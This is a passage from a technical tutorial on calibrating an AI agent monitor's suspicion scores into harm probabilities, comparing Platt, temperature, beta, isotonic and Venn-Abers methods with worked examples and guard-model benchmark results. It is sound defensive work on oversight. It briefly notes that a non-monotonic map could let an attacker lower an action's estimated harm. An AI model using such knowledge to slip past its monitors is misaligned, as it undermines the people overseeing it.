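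A first guess for the running example is a = 0.6 and b = −1.2. A score of 90 has log-odds of 2.197, so a·x + b = 0.118 and the probability is 0.53. A score of 99 has log-odds of 4.595, which gives a probability of 0.83. The branch deletion, which scored 85, gets 0.46. But 75% of the actions in the top band were harmful, so this guess underestimates the risk there.

### Fitting by log loss

The developer chooses a and b to minimise the log loss on the calibration set, applying the review weights if there are any. In the running example, if every action has the mean score of its band, the log loss is lowest at about a = 1.05 and b = −1.09.

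| | Score 10 | Score 30 | Score 50 | Score 70 | Score 90 | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share harmful | 3.6% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | |
| Score divided by 100 | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 0.434 |
| First guess (a = 0.6, b = −1.2) | 7.5% | 15% | 23% | 33% | 53% | 0.380 |
| Fitted map (a = 1.05, b = −1.09) | 3.2% | 12% | 25% | 45% | 77% | 0.358 |

Even the poor guess beats the raw scores, because it lowers the predictions for the many low-scoring actions. The fitted map gives the branch deletion, which scored 85, a probability of 68%. The earlier figure of 75% was higher because it was an average over all scores from 80 to 100, and 85 is in the lower half of that range.

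The standard errors of a and b are roughly 0.05 and 0.07 if the 2,000 actions are independent, and about twice that if they come from 100 tasks with similar actions. Either way, the slope could well be 1, so the monitor is not clearly overconfident, meaning that it spreads its predictions too widely. Its main fault is a bias towards flagging, so nearly all of the correction comes from b.

The minimum has a useful property. Setting the derivatives of the log loss to zero gives two conditions, where y is 1 for harmful actions and 0 for benign ones:

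Σ (y − p) = 0 and Σ x·(y − p) = 0

The first condition means that the average fitted probability equals the share of harmful actions in the calibration set, here 20%. Comparing the two is a quick check that the software has converged. The fitting problem is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one.

Platt did not use labels of exactly 1 and 0. With N₊ harmful and N₋ benign examples, he replaced them with these targets:

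t = (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) for a harmful action

t = 1 / (N₋ + 2) for a benign action

In the running example, Platt's targets are 0.9975 and 0.0006, which are so close to 1 and 0 that they barely change the fit. They matter more in small sets. If 5 harmful actions all score above 95 benign ones, ordinary log loss keeps falling as the slope grows, and the fitted probabilities end up practically at 0 and 1. With Platt's targets of 0.857 and 0.010, the best slope is finite. According to Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Platt softened the targets because he fitted his map on the classifier's own training data, where the scores look better than they are. Many later users leave the softening out. When harm is very rare, softening makes the fitted probabilities too high. With 2 harmful actions among 10,000, the targets add up to about 2.5, so the average fitted probability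 is 25% too high.

Any standard logistic regression routine can fit the map with 0/1 labels, as long as the developer turns off any penalty on the size of the coefficients. A hand-written version needs more care. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, found that Platt's published pseudocode computed the loss incorrectly. Even after they fixed the mistake, it produced an average of 589 overflow errors per problem on one of their two data sets. Their replacement produced none. Part of the remedy is to avoid computing 1 − p by subtraction, which loses nearly all precision when p is close to 1. With η = a·x + b, the loss for one action can instead be written as

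loss = ln(1 + exp(η)) − t·η

and, when η is large and positive, ln(1 + exp(η)) can be computed as η + ln(1 + exp(−η)). Lin and colleagues, like Platt, write the sigmoid as 1 / (1 + exp(A·f + B)), so anyone who copies A and B from their code into the formula used here must reverse both signs.

### Scores of exactly 0 and 100

A score of 0 or 100 has infinite log-odds, so the developer has to move it slightly inwards. For whole-number scores, half a step is a reasonable distance, which turns 0 into 0.5 and 100 into 99.5. A score of 100 then has log-odds of 5.3, compared with 4.6 for a score of 99. Programmers often use a much smaller margin, such as one in a million, only to prevent an error message. That gives a score of 100 log-odds of 13.8, three times those of 99, though the scores differ by one point. Under the fitted map, an action scoring 100 would get a probability of 98.9% with the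 half-step margin and 99.9999% with the one-in-a-million margin. A few harmless actions with a score of 100 would also pull the whole line down if their x were 13.8.

For a score based on votes, (m + 0.5) / (K + 1) also keeps the value strictly between 0 and 1, where m is the number of "unsafe" answers out of K. Ten votes out of ten become 0.955. The developer must use the same rule in fitting and in deployment. If the monitor gives many actions a score of 100, it is worth checking those actions separately, because the fraction that are harmful may not lie on the line that fits the other scores. Log-odds computed directly from unrounded token log-probabilities rarely need these steps.

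### Why the input should usually be log-odds

Some implementations feed the score itself, a number between 0 and 1, into the sigmoid. *Beyond sigmoids* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017) points out that no choice of a and b then leaves the score unchanged, so the method will make an already calibrated monitor less calibrated. If the input is the score's log-odds instead, setting a = 1 and b = 0 returns the original score.

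In *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) prove a related result about models trained on data with most of the common class removed. Even if such a model is perfect for its training data, Platt scaling can correct it only when applied to its log-odds, not its raw probabilities. They also prove that raw probabilities are the right input when the model's outputs cluster near the middle and have an S-shaped relation to the true probabilities. For cases in between, they recommend fitting a smooth curve to the log-odds instead of a straight line.

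The running example happens to fit the exception. The log-odds of the harmful share rise by ln 3, or about 1.1, with every 20 points of score, so a straight line in the raw score s passes through all five bands:

p = sigmoid(0.055·s − 3.85)

The raw-score map has a log loss of 0.356, against 0.358 for the map that uses log-odds. This difference is far too small to choose between them, and they give similar probabilities for the branch deletion (70% and 68%). At a score of 99, however, the raw-score map gives 83% and the log-odds map gives 98%. The data are grouped into bands of 20 points, which are too wide to show which is right, so the developer would have to count how many of the actions scoring above 95 were harmful.

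### When a straight line is exactly right

Kull and colleagues show where the formula comes from. Suppose the scores x of harmful actions follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁, those of benign actions follow one with mean μ₀, and both have the same variance σ². The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the difference between two squares:

ln LR(x) = [(x − μ₀)² − (x − μ₁)²] / (2σ²)

When the brackets are multiplied out, the x² terms cancel and a straight line remains. Adding the log-odds of the base rate π gives Platt's formula with

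a = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ²

b = ln(π / (1 − π)) − (μ₁² − μ₀²) / (2σ²)

The slope depends on the distance between the two groups' mean scores relative to their spread. The intercept depends on the base rate of the calibration set, so a fitted map needs correcting before it applies to a population where harm is rarer. If harmful scores average 1, benign scores average −1 and both have a variance of 1, the slope is 2, and at a base rate of 20% the intercept is −1.39.

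The formula requires only that the ratio of the two distributions have the same form as a ratio of two normal distributions with equal variance. Kull and colleagues note that some pairs of non-normal distributions also meet this condition.

With unequal variances the x² terms no longer cancel:

ln LR(x) = ln(σ₀/σ₁) + (x − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²) − (x − μ₁)² / (2σ₁²)

Suppose the benign scores have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, because the calibration set contains many hard negatives (benign actions that look suspicious). The log likelihood ratio becomes −0.375x² + 1.25x + 0.32. It peaks at x = 1.67, a score of 84, where the likelihood ratio is 3.9. Beyond that point, a higher score is weaker evidence of harm. At a score of 98 the ratio is about 0.6, which lowers the probability of harm below the base rate. A fitted straight line cannot follow this decline, so it would give the highest-scoring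 actions the highest probabilities of harm.

If the harmful scores are more spread out than the benign ones, perhaps because some attackers disguise their actions well enough to score near zero, the curve bends the other way. With a standard deviation of 2 for harmful scores and 1 for benign ones, a score of 2 out of 100 has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, but Platt scaling would rate the action as almost certainly safe. Real distributions seldom follow the normal shape that far out, so these ratios are only illustrations. Plotting the log-odds of the harmful share in each score band against x can reveal a bend. In the running example, the points rise a little more steeply in the middle than at the ends, but a straight line comes within five percentage points of the harmful share in every band.

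### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling keeps the slope and drops the intercept:

p = sigmoid(x / T)

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. A temperature T above 1 moves every probability towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves it away from 50%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made the method popular by showing that T alone, fitted by log loss, corrected most of the overconfidence of image and text classifiers. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same slope, a, to test whether forecasts were calibrated. In Cox's terms, a slope below 1 means that the probabilities "vary too much".

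An example from Kull and colleagues shows why a single number can be enough. If a classifier counts the same clue k times as if it were k independent clues, its log-odds are k times too large, and dividing them by T = k corrects them exactly. If a clue justifies a probability of 70% and a monitor counts it three times, the monitor outputs 93%. Dividing the log-odds by 3 brings the probability back to 70%.

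Temperature scaling cannot move the point at which p = 0.5. When x is 0, x/T is 0 for every T, so a score of 50 always means 50%. Temperature scaling therefore cannot correct scores that are consistently too high or too low. Guo and colleagues treat the fixed point as an advantage, because no verdict changes. Mattei and Loureiro prove that, among maps linear in the logits, temperature scaling is the only kind that never changes a verdict. This is of little use to a developer who sets the blocking threshold by how harmful each kind of error is, because blocking then depends on that threshold rather than on the verdict at 50%.

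In the running example, temperature scaling with T = 2.5 turns a score of 90 into 71%, close to the observed 75%. But it turns a score of 10 into 29%, though only 3.6% of those actions were harmful, and the average probability over all 2,000 actions rises to 42%. The log loss is 0.527, worse than the raw scores' 0.434. The temperature with the lowest log loss is 0.83, which only reduces it to 0.430. This temperature helps slightly with the many low scores, but it turns a score of 90 into 93%, even further from the observed 75%. Platt scaling reaches a log loss of 0.358 by moving the 50% point from a score of 50 to a score of 74.

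Fitting T can also go wrong when the calibration set is small. If the monitor's verdicts on that set are all correct, the log loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes every fitted probability toward 0 or 1. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring T to be at least 1, or smoothing the fit. Borrowing a value from elsewhere is no safer. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) multiplied the log-odds of language-model forecasts by √3, a slope used in earlier work to counter excessive caution, and the Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

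### Beta calibration

Kull and colleagues proposed an extension with three parameters, for scores q between 0 and 1:

logit(p) = a·ln q − b·ln(1 − q) + c

They derived it by assuming that harmful and benign scores follow beta rather than normal distributions, since beta distributions are confined to values between 0 and 1. If a = b, the map is Platt scaling on the log-odds, and if c is also 0, it is temperature scaling. Otherwise a controls the slope at low scores and b the slope at high scores. Separate slopes suit a monitor that is overconfident only when it flags: with a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, a score of 99 becomes 91% and a score of 1 stays at about 1%. To fit the map, the developer runs a logistic regression with ln q and −ln(1 − q) as its two inputs and checks that neither a nor b is negative, since a negative value can make the probability fall as suspicion rises. In tests on 41 data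 sets, beta calibration was significantly better than Platt scaling on raw probabilities for four of seven kinds of classifier, though some of that advantage may come from the use of logarithms. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) shows that the curve on log-odds axes is roughly two straight lines that always meet at q = 0.5. It therefore cannot follow a monitor whose pattern of errors changes at a score of 90.

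### Tests on agents and moderation models

*NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for agents that use tools, applied Platt scaling to a learned risk score, and the ECE fell from 0.085 to 0.013. The test set had only 128 synthetic examples, so an ECE of 0.013 amounts to fewer than two examples, and a few different labels could change it considerably. Most errors were actions the system allowed but should have blocked, and Platt scaling alone would not catch those at an equivalent threshold.

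Larger tests exist for content moderation. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) combined seven public safety benchmarks into a set of about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Six general-purpose models flagged each item or let it pass and gave a confidence from 1 to 10. Hu also recorded the token probabilities of the two answers. For each of 20 random splits, Hu fitted one temperature per model on half the items and measured ECE on the other half.

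| Model | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% | 10% | 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% | 40% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% | 19% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% | 15% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% | 85% | 8% |

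All the models were overconfident, and temperature scaling cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts. The fitted temperatures are large. At T = 9, a token probability of 99.99% becomes 74%.

Llama-3.1-8B still had an ECE of 11.8% after temperature scaling. It flagged 85% of the benign items, and a temperature can make those flags less confident but cannot turn them into passes. Before scaling, its calibration error was 3% on harmful items and 73% on benign ones, as one would expect from a strong bias toward flagging. An intercept would probably help, but Hu did not fit one. Any fitted intercept would also be specific to the prompt. On a benchmark of moral judgments, when Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the share of benign items that OLMo-2-7B flagged rose from 3% to 73%, and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%.

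A model with a low ECE was not necessarily a good moderator. Of the five models Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE before scaling but missed 54% of harmful items, more than any other. Hu left out Qwen2.5-32B because its runs mixed numerical precisions.

Hu found that stated confidence, with an ECE of 4% to 19%, was better calibrated than token probabilities for all six models. Token probabilities were better for all six at ranking the model's own errors, meaning that wrong verdicts were more often among the least confident. After temperature scaling, token probabilities also had the lower ECE for all but OLMo-2-7B. Since a calibration map can fix calibration but not ranking, a developer with labels has good reason to start from token probabilities if the API provides them.

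### Carrying a temperature to new data

In the earlier study of nine guard models, Liu and colleagues found that the lowest average ECE was 14.4% for judging prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for judging responses (MD-Judge). To test how well a temperature fitted on one dataset works on others, they fitted each model's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which the safe ones resemble unsafe ones, and applied it unchanged to the other benchmarks.

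The gains were small. For Meta's original Llama Guard, average ECE fell from 28.5% to 26.3% on prompts and from 22.7% to 19.4% on responses. MD-Judge's calibration got worse, with ECE rising from 11.4% to 14.5%. In one benchmark, all 239 prompts were harmful, and Llama Guard labeled half of them safe. Its ECE there fell only from 68.1% to 66.7% because so many of its verdicts were wrong.

Fitting the temperature on labels from the same dataset as the test examples worked better, even with few labels. For three Llama Guard models, Liu and colleagues fitted it on 100 examples from the training half of WildGuardMix and tested it on the other half. The original Llama Guard's ECE on prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% using the temperature fitted on XSTest. On responses, the XSTest temperature raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, while the WildGuardMix temperature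 lowered it to 8.6%. A hundred labelled actions from the developer's own agents may therefore be more useful than a large public dataset, at least for fitting a single parameter.

Liu and colleagues searched for temperatures up to 5, but five of the six models in Hu's study needed a higher one. A developer should therefore check that the fitted temperature isn't at the edge of the search range.

### Contextual calibration, for when there are no labels

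Liu and colleagues also tested a method that needs no labelled examples. In contextual calibration, the developer gives the model an input without content, such as a single space, and records the probability of each verdict. Dividing every later probability by the matching recorded one, then rescaling, removes whatever preference the model has before it reads anything. In log-odds this is a subtraction:

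logit(p) = x − x₀

where x₀ is the log-odds of "unsafe" for the blank input. The result is Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −x₀. Contextual calibration thus supplies the intercept that temperature scaling lacks, though it leaves the slope alone.

On prompts, contextual calibration gave the lowest average ECE for four of the six guard models tested. On responses, it made seven of nine worse. Its likely weakness is that it treats a guard's "safe" prediction for a blank input as bias, even though that prediction is correct. WildGuard assigned a 99.5% probability of "safe" to an input containing only a space. Contextual calibration therefore multiplied the odds of "unsafe" by about 200 for every prompt, and WildGuard's average ECE rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. Llama Guard assigned 75.5%, so the method multiplied its odds by about 3, and its ECE fell from 28.5% to 25.8%.

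Contextual calibration would match the running example's fitted intercept of −1.09 only if the monitor gave a blank action a score of about 75. A blank action would more plausibly score below 50, in which case contextual calibration would raise all the probabilities when they need to come down. Batch calibration, a variant, uses the model's average probabilities over a batch of unlabelled examples instead of its probabilities on a blank input. It does badly when one class dominates the batch, because it corrects for a real imbalance as if it were bias. Batches from deployment would have this problem, since nearly all of an agent's actions are benign.

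### What verdict confidence leaves untested

Both moderation studies measure the calibration of verdict confidence, not of harm probabilities. This does not affect the fitted temperatures, because log loss for a two-class forecast is the same whether the forecast is expressed as confidence in the verdict or as a probability of harm. The ECE figures, however, need caution. In the running example, raw scores of 10 and 90 both imply 90% confidence in the verdict, and 93% of those verdicts are correct. Scores of 30 and 70 imply 70% confidence, and 77% of those verdicts are correct. By this measure the monitor looks slightly underconfident, even though its harm probabilities are 15 points too high at a score of 90 and 20 points too high at 70.

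Neither study tests small probabilities in a population where almost everything is benign, because half of Hu's items are harmful and the benchmarks used by Liu and colleagues range from about 13% harmful to 100%. Both studies also concern text rather than agents' actions. Hu has released each model's verdict and confidence for every item, which would let others fit an intercept as well as a temperature and group the items by probability of harm. A developer can run the same comparison on labelled actions scored by its monitor, by fitting both maps on some tasks, applying them to the remaining tasks, and comparing the predicted and observed shares of harm separately for low and high scores.

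## Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression fits the calibration map to the labels, assuming only that the probability of harm never falls as the suspicion score rises. Platt scaling instead assumes the map's shape and fits only two parameters. *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2002) introduced isotonic regression as a way to calibrate any classifier that ranks its examples. The statistical method itself dates from 1955.

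Among all non-decreasing functions m of the score, isotonic regression finds the one with the smallest

Σᵢ wᵢ · (m(sᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where sᵢ, yᵢ and wᵢ are the score, the 0/1 label and the review weight of action i. The same function also minimises the log loss on the calibration set, so the choice between the two losses makes no difference here. The fit uses only the order of the scores. The developer therefore doesn't have to convert them to log-odds, and scores of 0 and 100 cause no trouble as inputs.

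### The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Sort the actions by score and put those with equal scores in one group. Each group's starting value is its share of harmful actions.
2. Go up from the lowest score, comparing each group with the one below it.
3. If a group has a lower value than the one below it, merge the two. The new value is the number of harmful actions in the merged block divided by the number of all its actions (using weighted counts if there are weights).
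4. Compare the merged block with the block below it and merge again if they are out of order. Then continue upwards.

Merging is the right response because the best non-decreasing fit gives two groups in the wrong order the same value, and the single value with the least squared error is the average of their labels. Here is a small invented calibration set of 305 actions, separate from the 2,000 of the running example:

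| Score | Harmful / all | Share harmful | Isotonic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2/100 | 2% | 2% |
| 30 | 8/100 | 8% | 7.3% |
| 50 | 3/50 | 6% | 7.3% |
| 70 | 12/40 | 30% | 30% |
| 90 | 9/10 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 5/5 | 100% | 100% |

The share falls from 8% at a score of 30 to 6% at 50, so the two groups merge and both get 11/150, or 7.3%. This is above the 2% at a score of 10, so the merging stops there. If 8 of the 100 actions at a score of 10 were harmful, the merged 7.3% would be below that group's 8%, and all three groups would merge at 19/250, or 7.6%. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) notes that the running time of pooling grows only in proportion to the number of examples; sorting the scores takes longer.

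Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007), in *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull*, showed that pooling is equivalent to taking the convex hull of the ROC curve. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the flagging threshold is lowered, and the slope of each segment is the likelihood ratio of the scores it covers. The slope should decrease along the curve. In the example, it rises from 0.44 at a score of 50 to 0.59 at a score of 30, so the curve sags there. A straight line across the sag has a slope of 0.54, the likelihood ratio of the merged block.

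In the running example, the harmful shares of the five bands already rise from 3.6% to 75%, so isotonic regression on the bands leaves them unchanged. The branch deletion gets 75%, compared with 68% from Platt scaling, and the log loss is 0.356 instead of 0.358. If the regression used the individual scores instead of bands, the algorithm would determine the steps, and there would probably be many more of them.

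### Plateaus, gaps and small groups

The merged block in the small example assigns a probability of 7.3% to 150 of the 305 actions. Merging scores of 30 and 50 loses nothing if the difference between them is only noise, but it discards information from the monitor if they carry different risks. Berta and colleagues warn that a binned ECE can't detect this loss, because it ignores how well the probabilities separate the two classes. The developer should keep the raw score next to the probability so that reviewers can rank actions that share a probability.

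Isotonic regression does not determine a unique value between observed scores. Nothing in the small calibration set scored 85, and any value from 30% to 90% would keep the map non-decreasing without changing the error. The Python library scikit-learn draws a straight line between the neighbouring values, which gives the branch deletion 30% + (15/20) × 60% = 75%. This matches the 75% from the running example only by coincidence. A map that holds each value until the next observed score would give 30%. If the developer blocks actions above 50%, the command is blocked under the first method and allowed under the second.

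By default, scikit-learn returns a missing value for any score outside the range of the calibration set. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) instead uses the library's clipping option, which treats such a score as if it were the nearest one in that set.

The high steps in the example are also the least certain. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 9 harmful actions out of 10 runs from 55% to nearly 100%, and for 5 out of 5 it runs from 48% to 100%. If one of those five labels were wrong, the top two groups would merge at 13/15, or 87%. Platt scaling uses all 305 actions to estimate its two parameters, so the many low-scoring actions help determine the probability at a score of 100. In isotonic regression, they affect that probability only if pooling puts them in the same group as the top scores. Isotonic regression is therefore most erratic where harmful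 examples are few.

### When higher scores do not mean more harm

The monotonic assumption is that the share of harmful actions never falls as the score rises. The monitor can still rank some pairs of actions incorrectly. The dip from 8% to 6% is no evidence against the assumption, because the 2-point difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

Reading the actions usually reveals the cause of a real violation. Suppose a monitor gives its highest scores to commands that delete whole directories, and the agent often harmlessly deletes temporary build folders. Of the 40 actions that score 100, only 12 are harmful, while 9 of the 10 that score 90 are harmful, as before. The difference is now 60 points with a standard error of about 17, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Isotonic regression merges the groups at 21/50 and gives both a probability of 42%, which is less than half the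 true share at 90 and well above the 30% at 100.

The software does all this without a warning, so the developer should plot the shares before pooling and inspect any large block whose parts differ by more than chance would explain. If the false alarms have a recognisable feature, such as a path in a temporary folder, the developer can correct the monitor and rescore the calibration set, or fit a separate map for that kind of command. *Binary classifier calibration using an ensemble of piecewise linear regression models* (Naeini and Cooper, 2017) calls monotonicity the key limitation of isotonic calibration and averages over "near-isotonic" maps, which may decrease in places. Where a map decreases, an attacker could lower an action's estimated probability of harm by making the action look more suspicious.

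### Why the map returns exactly 0 and 1

Isotonic regression assigns a value of 1 to the top group if every action in it is harmful, and 0 to the bottom group if every action in it is benign. With finely graded scores, this almost always happens. All the benign actions that score below the lowest-scoring harmful one form a step at 0, and all the harmful actions that score above the highest-scoring benign one form a step at 1.

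In the running example's lowest band, 30 of 840 actions are harmful. If each action had its own score and the harmful ones were spread evenly through the band, about 26 benign actions would come before the first harmful one. Isotonic regression uses the labels to place its steps, so the first step would end just before that harmful action. The map would give all 26 benign actions a probability of zero, though the true share of harmful actions at those scores is 3.6%.

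If isotonic regression assigns even one benign test action a harm probability of 1, the average log loss over the test set is infinite. This problem doesn't show up on the calibration set, because every action there with a fitted probability of 0 or 1 has the matching label.

Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, ran into this problem when they calibrated six kinds of classifier on 1,000 examples of census data and tested them on about 44,000. Isotonic regression had an infinite log loss for all six, but a better Brier score than Platt scaling for five. The Brier score limits the penalty for any one mistake to 1, so a few confident errors hardly affect it. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026), a larger comparison on tabular data, found that isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 3.7%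 on average but slightly raised the log loss, which would fit the same explanation.

A probability of zero has practical consequences beyond an infinite loss. It implies that no reviewer ever needs to look at the action, however bad the damage would be, and it stays at zero after any later correction for the base rate.

### Smoothing the extreme steps

The crudest fix is to clip the output, for example to between 0.001 and 0.999. This makes the log loss finite, but its size then depends on a limit that the data don't justify. A benign action assigned the upper limit has a log loss of 6.9 if that limit is 0.999 and 13.8 if it is 0.999999.

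Pseudo-counts make the limit depend on the amount of evidence. The developer adds one imaginary harmful action and one imaginary benign action to an extreme step with h harmful actions out of n:

p = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

For the top step, 5/5 becomes 6/7, or 86%. That is lower than the 90% at the step below, so the developer has to pool again with the imaginary actions included. Scores of 90 and 100 then both get 15/17, or 88%.

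Vovk and colleagues mention a neater version, suggested by a reviewer of their paper. It adds two dummy actions before fitting, a benign one scored above all others and a harmful one scored below all others. Both are in the wrong order, so the algorithm merges them into the real data. In the small example, the top two groups become 14/16 (87.5%) and the bottom group becomes 3/101 (3.0%). For the 26 benign actions in the running example, the first merged value is 1/27, or 3.7%, very close to the true share.

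*Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) suggests merging an extreme block with its neighbour when a plot shows the block fitting too few observations too closely. Merging the top two groups by hand would give 14/15, or 93%. This works only if the neighbour contains both kinds of label, and the decision to merge is subjective unless one tests it on held-out data.

### Centred isotonic regression

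Centred isotonic regression removes the plateaus. It assigns each block's value to a single point, the mean score of the block, and draws straight lines between those points. With s̄ₖ as the mean score of block k and hₖ as its harmful share, a score s between two block centres gets

p = hₖ + (s − s̄ₖ) / (s̄ₖ₊₁ − s̄ₖ) · (hₖ₊₁ − hₖ)

In the small example, the merged block has 100 actions with a score of 30 and 50 actions with a score of 50, so its centre is the mean score, 36.7. A score of 30 now maps to 6.0% and a score of 50 to 16.4%, instead of 7.3% for both.

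Centring restores the order of the scores, but 16.4% is too high for a group in which 3 of 50 actions were harmful, because the line rising to 30% at a score of 70 pulls it up. Ordinary isotonic regression keeps the average probability equal to the share of harmful actions in the calibration set, here 12.8%, and centring raises it to 13.8%. The average therefore needs checking when a steep rise is next to a wide plateau. Centring still seems to be an improvement in general, since Berta and colleagues found that it outperformed the ordinary version in their benchmark. It doesn't fix the ends, though, and the top block in the example still has a value of 1.

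### Venn-Abers prediction

Venn-Abers prediction avoids certainty by asking how much one more label would change the fit. ("Abers" comes from the initials of the five authors of the 1955 paper on isotonic regression.) For each new action, the method

1. adds the action to the calibration set with the label 0, fits isotonic regression and reads off the value at its score, p₀;
2. replaces the label with 1, fits again and reads off p₁.

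Labelling the branch deletion, which scored 85, as benign merges it with the group at 70 and gives p₀ = 12/41, or 29%. Labelling it as harmful merges it with the group at 90 and gives p₁ = 10/11, or 91%. Linear interpolation between the neighbouring steps gave 75% and did not show that the calibration set has no actions near 85. At a score of 30, p₀ and p₁ are 11/151 and 12/151, less than one percentage point apart.

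A threshold rule needs a single number. Vovk and colleagues choose the p for which the extra log loss is the same whichever label turns out to be true:

ln(p₁ / p) = ln((1 − p₀) / (1 − p)), so p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

This gives 56% for the branch deletion. With N₊ harmful and N₋ benign calibration examples, the result always lies between 1/(N₋ + 2) and (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2), the same limits as Platt's softened targets. For the small calibration set, the methods compare as follows:

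| Score | Isotonic | With two dummy actions | Centred | Venn-Abers pair | Venn-Abers, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 2.0%, 3.0% | 2.9% |
| 30 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 6.0% | 7.3%, 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 16.4% | 7.3%, 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 70 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 29%, 32% | 31% |
| 85 | 75% | 73% | 75% | 29%, 91% | 56% |
| 90 | 90% | 87.5% | 90% | 82%, 91% | 83% |
| 100 | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 87.5%, 100% | 89% |

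The merged number is closer to p₁ when both values are small. At a score of 10 it is 2.9%, as if about three of the 100 actions had been harmful instead of two. When the calibration set has only a handful of harmful examples, counting an extra one at each step considerably overestimates the probability of harm.

If the new action and the calibration actions are independent draws from the same population, the value in the pair that was fitted with the true label is guaranteed to be perfectly calibrated. When the fit uses the true label, the new action is equally likely to be any member of its block, so its chance of being harmful is the block's harmful share, which is the value the fit assigns. But nobody knows the true label when the decision has to be made, so Petej and Vovk (2026), in *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors*, interpret the range between the two values as approximately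 calibrated if it is narrow enough. The guarantee is of little help for a range as wide as 29% to 91%, and it doesn't cover the merged number.

The gap between p₀ and p₁ is not a confidence interval. At a score of 70, where 12 of 40 actions were harmful, p₀ is 29% and p₁ is 32%, while the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 17% to 47%. The gap is useful for detecting scores where the calibration set has almost no examples, and a developer could send every action with a wide gap to a reviewer.

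The conditions of the guarantee rarely hold for agents. Actions from the same task resemble each other, and a calibration set in which 20% of actions are harmful does not represent a deployment in which 1 in 1,000 is. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering* (2026) faces a similar problem in predicting when drivers will change lanes. It acknowledges that the guarantee does not strictly apply, but still uses the pair as an indicator of uncertainty.

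Vovk and colleagues show how to compute the results of both fits in advance, so each action needs only a lookup instead of two new fits. For a monitor that gives whole-number scores from 0 to 100, the calibration map is a table of 101 pairs.

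## Choosing among the three methods

For the branch deletion, Platt scaling gave 68% and isotonic regression gave 75%, a difference that would rarely change a decision. The methods differ more at the ends of the scale and when harmful examples are scarce. Several comparisons from 2026 measure how much more, but none used an agent monitor.

### Evidence from tables and images

CalArena, the benchmark by Berta and colleagues, covers nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing a trained classifier with a dataset. Of these, 1,159 have two classes, as in predicting harm or no harm. Among the two-class experiments, 832 use classical models on tabular data, 314 use newer models on tabular data, and 13 use image classifiers. The researchers froze each classifier's predictions, fitted every calibration method on a validation set, and scored the results on a test set.

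The methods are ranked by how much they reduce the Brier score. Since no calibration map can improve the separation between the classes, a lower Brier score must come from better calibration. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also gets worse when a map merges scores that carry different risks. On the classical tabular data, a histogram with ten equally filled bins reduced ECE more than any other method but worsened the Brier score the most.

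The average improvements, multiplied by 100, were as follows (a minus sign means that the method made the predictions worse):

| Method | Classical tabular: Brier | Classical tabular: log loss | Newer tabular: Brier | Newer tabular: log loss | Images: Brier | Images: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt on log-odds | 0.30 | 1.11 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 3.39 | 102 |
| Platt on raw probabilities | 0.16 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 1.08 | 110 |
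| Temperature scaling | 0.24 | 1.26 | 0.14 | 1.23 | 2.81 | 102 |
| Beta calibration | 0.34 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 1.43 | 3.17 | 112 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.23 | −16.2 | 0.15 | −2.9 | 3.02 | −23.4 |
| Centred isotonic | 0.30 | −16.2 | 0.21 | −3.0 | 2.60 | −37.5 |
| Venn-Abers | 0.28 | 1.62 | 0.16 | 1.28 | 3.48 | 115 |

Across the three groups, isotonic regression ranked 12th, 10th and 8th of 20 on the Brier score, with the uncalibrated predictions counted among the 20. It ranked 20th, 18th and 18th on log loss, probably because it gives some probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. Centred isotonic regression, which does not change the ends of the map, did just as badly on log loss. Venn-Abers prediction also uses isotonic fits but never returns 0 or 1, and it improved log loss in all three groups.

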